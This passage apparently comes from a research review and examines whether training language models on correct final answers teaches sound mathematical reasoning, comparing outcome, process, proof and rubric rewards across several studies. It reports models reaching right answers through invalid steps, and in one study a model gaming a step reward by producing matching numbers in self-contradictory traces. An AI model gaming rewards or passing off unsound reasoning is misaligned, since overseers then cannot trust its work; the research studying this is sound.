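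There is also evidence that written steps can reflect how a model reaches its answer. In some systems, a separate program calculates the answer from the model's written steps, so the answer depends on them by design. When researchers add a hint to a question, reasoning models mention its influence more often than other models do, though far from always. Traces are also more informative when a task requires a long chain of computation, because a network does a limited amount of work for each word it writes. If the calculation is long enough, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

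Neither side has a decisive experiment. Finding an answer in the hidden states shows that the information was there, but not that the model used it, and Wang treats such findings as suggestive. Many of the other studies changed the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at the same time. Wang proposes a cleaner test that changes the meaning of a step while keeping computation constant. If the model reasons through the text, its answer should change to match the new step, and filler of the same length should work less well than the original steps.

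A trace may well be better evidence of how a model got its answer on some problems than on others. A model can reduce 16/64 to 1/4 without writing anything, so a valid division in its trace is weak evidence that it got the answer that way. Valid steps are better evidence when the calculation is too long for the model to do without writing. Errors behind correct answers are also more common on such problems, so a judge who reads the trace has more errors to find and more reason to think they mattered to the answer.

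## Does training on correct answers teach correct reasoning?

Developers largely train mathematical reasoning on problems with a checkable final answer, according to *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), and benchmarks use the same kind of problem. In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program compares their final answers with the reference answer. The training algorithm then updates the model to make solutions like those with matching answers more likely.

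A false positive on a benchmark inflates the score. In training it also changes the model, because the update reinforces the whole rewarded solution, including its bad steps. If the pupil gets a sweet for every right answer, he or she will strike out digits with more confidence after 16/64 and 19/95. A few fractions like 12/24, where striking out the 2s gives the wrong answer, would discourage the habit, so what the pupil learns depends on how often the false rule fails on the practice problems.

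### Feedback on answers and on steps

Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. For their purest form of outcome supervision, they prompted the model with five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on those that reached the right answer. They repeated this over several rounds. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, and some versions also used human labels for individual steps.

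Annotators then looked for major mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers from each model. These are five of the versions:

| Training | How the team picked one of 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
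| Imitation, then right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation, then step rewards | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The lower end of each range counts an error only if both raters marked one, and the upper end counts any error that either rater marked.

With majority voting, the model trained only on right answers was nearly as accurate as the imitator, but a larger share of its correct answers had bad steps. Using a reward model to pick the solutions lowered that share to 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the method Uesato and colleagues call their best process-based one. The ranges for these two figures overlap, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

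Rewarding correct answers did no visible harm to the reasoning of a model that had first learned from worked solutions. When solutions were chosen by majority vote, this extra training raised the model's rate of reasoning errors from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. When a reward model chose the solutions, the rate after the extra training was 3.7%.

In one of the bad traces, the model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but justified the second multiplication by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". A reward for correct answers can't discourage such a sentence as long as the right multiplication follows it.

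One of the reward models learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched the answer labels 77% of the time but, surprisingly, matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, even though it was not trained on any. The result was similar when the team looked only at the last step, so solutions that begin well and fail later don't seem to explain the difference. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer.

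When they trained on this reward model's scores instead of the answer match, the rate of bad steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not happen in other fields, because in mathematics bad steps rarely lead to the right answer. That description of mathematics fits GSM8K but, as the ProcessBench audit showed, not harder sets such as Omni-MATH.

### Choosing between finished solutions

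Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH, using a model based on GPT-4 and many more labels. They trained only the reward models, not the model that wrote the solutions, so their results concern how well a reward model chooses among solutions, not what a model learns from rewards.

For each of 500 problems, the process reward model, trained on PRM800K's step labels, chose one of up to 1,860 solutions, and a program checked its answer. The chosen answer was correct 78.2% of the time. The model scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 98% each would score 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, with 100 solutions to choose from, it chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

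The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, better controlled experiment. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with one of three kinds of label: a judgement of every step, a single judgement of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer.

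Training on step verdicts worked best with every amount of data. Whole-solution verdicts were noticeably better than answer checks, although both give one label per solution. Lightman and colleagues attribute this difference to false positives, solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and that the answer check labels as correct. Such labels did harm even though the test scored only final answers. They add that MATH may exaggerate the problem, and they regard the whole-solution verdict as the fairer form of outcome supervision. Because the test checked only answers, it doesn't show how many of the chosen solutions were sound.

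### Why answer rewards can favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answer rewards teach sound reasoning even though nobody checks the steps. They analyse a training method called GRPO, which compares each solution with a group of others that the model wrote for the same problem:

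advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a share p of the model's traces is sound. A sound trace reaches the right answer with probability a, and an unsound one with probability b. In the terms used earlier for benchmark scores, a is 1 − s and b is the guess rate g. In a large group, the average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. Subtracting this from a and from b gives the average lead or deficit of each kind of trace:

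sound: a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b)

unsound: b − [pa + (1 − p)b] = −p(a − b)

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages. If a is greater than b, the average advantage is positive for sound traces and negative for unsound ones, so p should rise.

The strength of the push depends on the gap between a and b. With a = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the average advantages are:

| b | Sound traces | Unsound traces |
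|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.97 | −0.24 |
| 0.85 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.17 | +0.04 |

Training that rewards only correct answers favours unsound traces if they succeed more often than sound ones, and favours neither if they succeed equally often. For example, if the pupil practised only on the four fractions where striking out digits works, b would be 1, and striking would earn more sweets than dividing properly with an occasional slip.

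### False methods that succeed too often

Because b is an average over all unsound traces, it can be low even when some of them use a false rule that usually gives the right answer. Suppose 20% of a model's traces are sound and right 90% of the time, 20% use a false rule that is right 80% of the time, and the other 60% are right 5% of the time. Then b is about 0.24, far below a, so the conclusion about averages holds. But the average reward across all traces is 0.37, and the average for the false rule is 0.43 higher. Training will therefore make both the false rule and the sound method more common, mostly by reducing the share of traces in the third group. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce a model's mistaken habits when they happen to produce right answers.

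They also assume a large group. If only 1% of a model's solutions to a hard problem are sound, a group of 16 will contain no sound solutions 85% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how the model can then settle on a wrong approach during training before it has produced a rare correct one. The trained model does better on a single attempt, but with many attempts it solves fewer problems than it did before training.

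*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) applies similar reasoning to single steps. In its simplified model of training, rewarding correct answers strengthens a step exactly when the model reaches the correct answer more often with that step than without it. Whether training strengthens a correct step depends on what the model tends to do next.

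In one of their examples, the model receives a 1 or a 2 with equal probability and has to write two more digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 only if the model received a 1, and it rejects everything else. Writing 1, 1 is the sound method, and writing 2, 2 is a false rule that works half the time. Let q be the probability that the model writes a 1 at each step. If it writes a 1 first, it succeeds with probability q. If it writes a 2 first, it succeeds with probability (1 − q)/2. Starting with 1 gives a higher chance of success only if q is more than one third.

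Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with very large batches, a model that starts above one third reaches 100% success, while one that starts below one third settles at 50%. The weaker model could write 1, 1 from the beginning, but its correct first digits rarely led to success.

In this theory, answer rewards work well when each wrong step lowers the chance of success by a fixed factor, because the number of training rounds needed then grows only with the square of the number of steps. Barzilai and colleagues think most reasoning problems for language models meet this condition. The opposite extreme is a puzzle where the model has to multiply certain numbers from a row of +1s and −1s without being told which ones. Every wrong selection gives the right product half the time, so a correct choice about one number helps only if all the other choices are correct too. With ten numbers and a model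 that starts by choosing at random, a correct choice raises the chance of success by a factor of only 1 + 1/512 compared with a wrong one.

### Counting only sound successes

Wen and colleagues made their argument in response to a puzzling result. Answer rewards improve a model's score on one attempt, but Yue and colleagues had found that the untrained model catches up when both get many attempts. The usual measure is Pass@K, which requires only one right answer in K attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training only makes the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

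When K is large, a model can solve many problems by luck. On the AIME, 1,024 random guesses per problem would find the right answer to 64% of the problems. Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the K attempts has both a right answer and a correct, complete reasoning trace.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained on answer rewards. By Pass@K, the original model caught up with the trained one as K increased, and sometimes overtook it. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the original model's training data ended. Training made less difference on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and no difference on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

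A person couldn't read so many traces, so the judge was an 8-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each trace and found the same gap whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them. They checked its verdicts by hand only on some of the hardest problems. Repeating the runs doesn't remove a bias they all share, and judges tend to accept bad steps when the answer is right. With 1,024 attempts, a model gets credit for a problem if the judge wrongly accepts even one trace. Such mistakes probably helped the original model more, since it had more right answers with unsound reasoning, so the true gap may be wider. But the gap may be narrower if the judge accepted bad steps more readily when they were written in the trained model's style.

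Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of correct answers that had a sound reasoning trace. This share rose from the first steps onwards, as expected from their argument. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Answer rewards can do little about those flaws, because when every solution in a group has the right answer, every reward equals the average and GRPO does not reinforce any solution over another.

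The choice of model is another reason for caution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that lists findings on both sides of the dispute, includes evidence that even spurious rewards improve Qwen2.5 models. Some of the improvement Wen and colleagues saw in a Qwen2.5 model may therefore not depend on rewarding correct answers.

### Rewarding the proof

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to look for a reward not based on final answers. Problems that ask for a proof often have no final answer to match, and an answer reward can reward flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer. The paper reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often accepted invalid proofs as correct when asked to check them.

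They began by training a verifier, a language model that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its problems and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer it came to their scores:

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

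This reward has the same weakness as an answer reward, because a verifier can give a bad proof the correct score of 0 while citing an error that isn't there. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. On proofs held back from training, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they aren't an independent measure.

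The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward combined the two tasks:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

A model that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect scores 0. If it accurately explains why the proof fails, it scores 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. This scoring encourages the model to look for mistakes in its own work and fix them before it finishes.

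As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. To label new proofs, the team ran the verifier many times and used the meta-verifier to check the problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no run found a genuine problem, the proof got a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

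DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Experts marked the proofs, so these scores don't depend on the model's own verifier. The model needed extensive search to get these results, starting with 64 proofs for each problem, analysing each one 64 times, and revising the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues didn't train the same model on answers alone for comparison, so the results show that proof rewards can work, but not how much they add over answer rewards.

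Other teams have since adopted the approach. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), from NVIDIA, largely follows the same reward design and trains on problems that the model had solved in one to three of four attempts. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) first trains the model with a reward for right answers, which builds its ability to search for solutions. It then uses DeepSeekMath-V2's proof reward, because many olympiad solutions with right answers still contain gaps or leave out cases.

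### Comparing rewards on the same model

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* makes a more direct comparison. The team trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same 9,000 problems. One copy was rewarded for each correct answer. The other was rewarded with a score from 0 to 10, which a reward model assigned to the whole solution using a rubric written for that problem.

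With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the answer-trained copy found the right answer to 57.9% of the problems, but a judge accepted the reasoning for only 26.7%. The other copy found the right answer to 83.9%, with accepted reasoning for 62.6%. Jumps to a right answer without a derivation fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer derivations with more room for small mistakes.

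Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores for training the reward model, and judged the final solutions. Human checks found that its judgements weren't biased towards either copy. But the second copy had learned indirectly from Gemini, a much stronger model, and the team acknowledges that it can't separate this benefit from the effect of marking the reasoning.

Rewarding steps can also lead to unsound reasoning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on GSM8K and rewarded steps whose numbers matched the reference solution. It answered 63.7% of the test questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for a copy trained on answers. But on 45 questions examined more closely, only 22% of its traces were valid, compared with 40% for the answer-trained copy. Its traces were long and often contradicted themselves. Matching numbers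 don't show that a step follows from the previous ones, and the model learned to produce the numbers. Giving 90% of the reward weight to the steps and 10% to the answer produced 60% valid traces, but with only 45 questions, these differences in validity are rough.

Studies from 2026 that compare models before and after training on correct answers don't find a reliable improvement in reasoning. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), models that work with both images and text gave more right answers after such training. But the share of questions with both a right answer and reasoning that supported it didn't change, because more of the right answers came with reasoning that pointed to a different answer. That share was 47.4% with rewards for correct answers and 54.7% with a reward that also ranked the correct solutions by their reasoning.

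In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut each reasoning trace short at successive points to see whether the model already favoured its final answer. They also had another model work out the answer from the trace, with and without the question. A trace that contains all the necessary information should lead to the same answer both times.

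After training, the answer depended less on the trace in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the trace became less sufficient in 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a copy of the model trained to answer without writing any reasoning did about as well. These measures concern faithfulness and completeness more than validity, so the pupil's invalid method of striking out both sixes in 16/64 could score well on both.

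Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to train the model on a small number of a stronger model's traces before rewarding it for correct answers. On eight tasks with poor traces, 64 examples were enough to raise both measures substantially. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which improved the traces without lowering accuracy.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared "thinking" models, which write long traces before answering, with ordinary ones. They used GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces from 15 open models. The thinking models corrected themselves, tested alternatives and expressed doubt far more often. But expressions of doubt were slightly more common in wrong solutions, and testing alternatives had almost no link to correctness. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was closely linked to right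 answers, yet thinking models showed it no more often than the others. GPT-4o was given the reference answer when labelling the traces, which may have strengthened that link.

On MATH-500, the thinking models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces that contained at least one failure, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models. Nyandwi and colleagues call this recovery. It includes both errors that the model found and repaired and lucky guesses, so a higher rate can mean better self-correction or more false positives. Answer rewards alone can't explain the differences between the two kinds of model, because two versions of the open model OLMo-3 showed the same pattern before either had gone through reinforcement learning.
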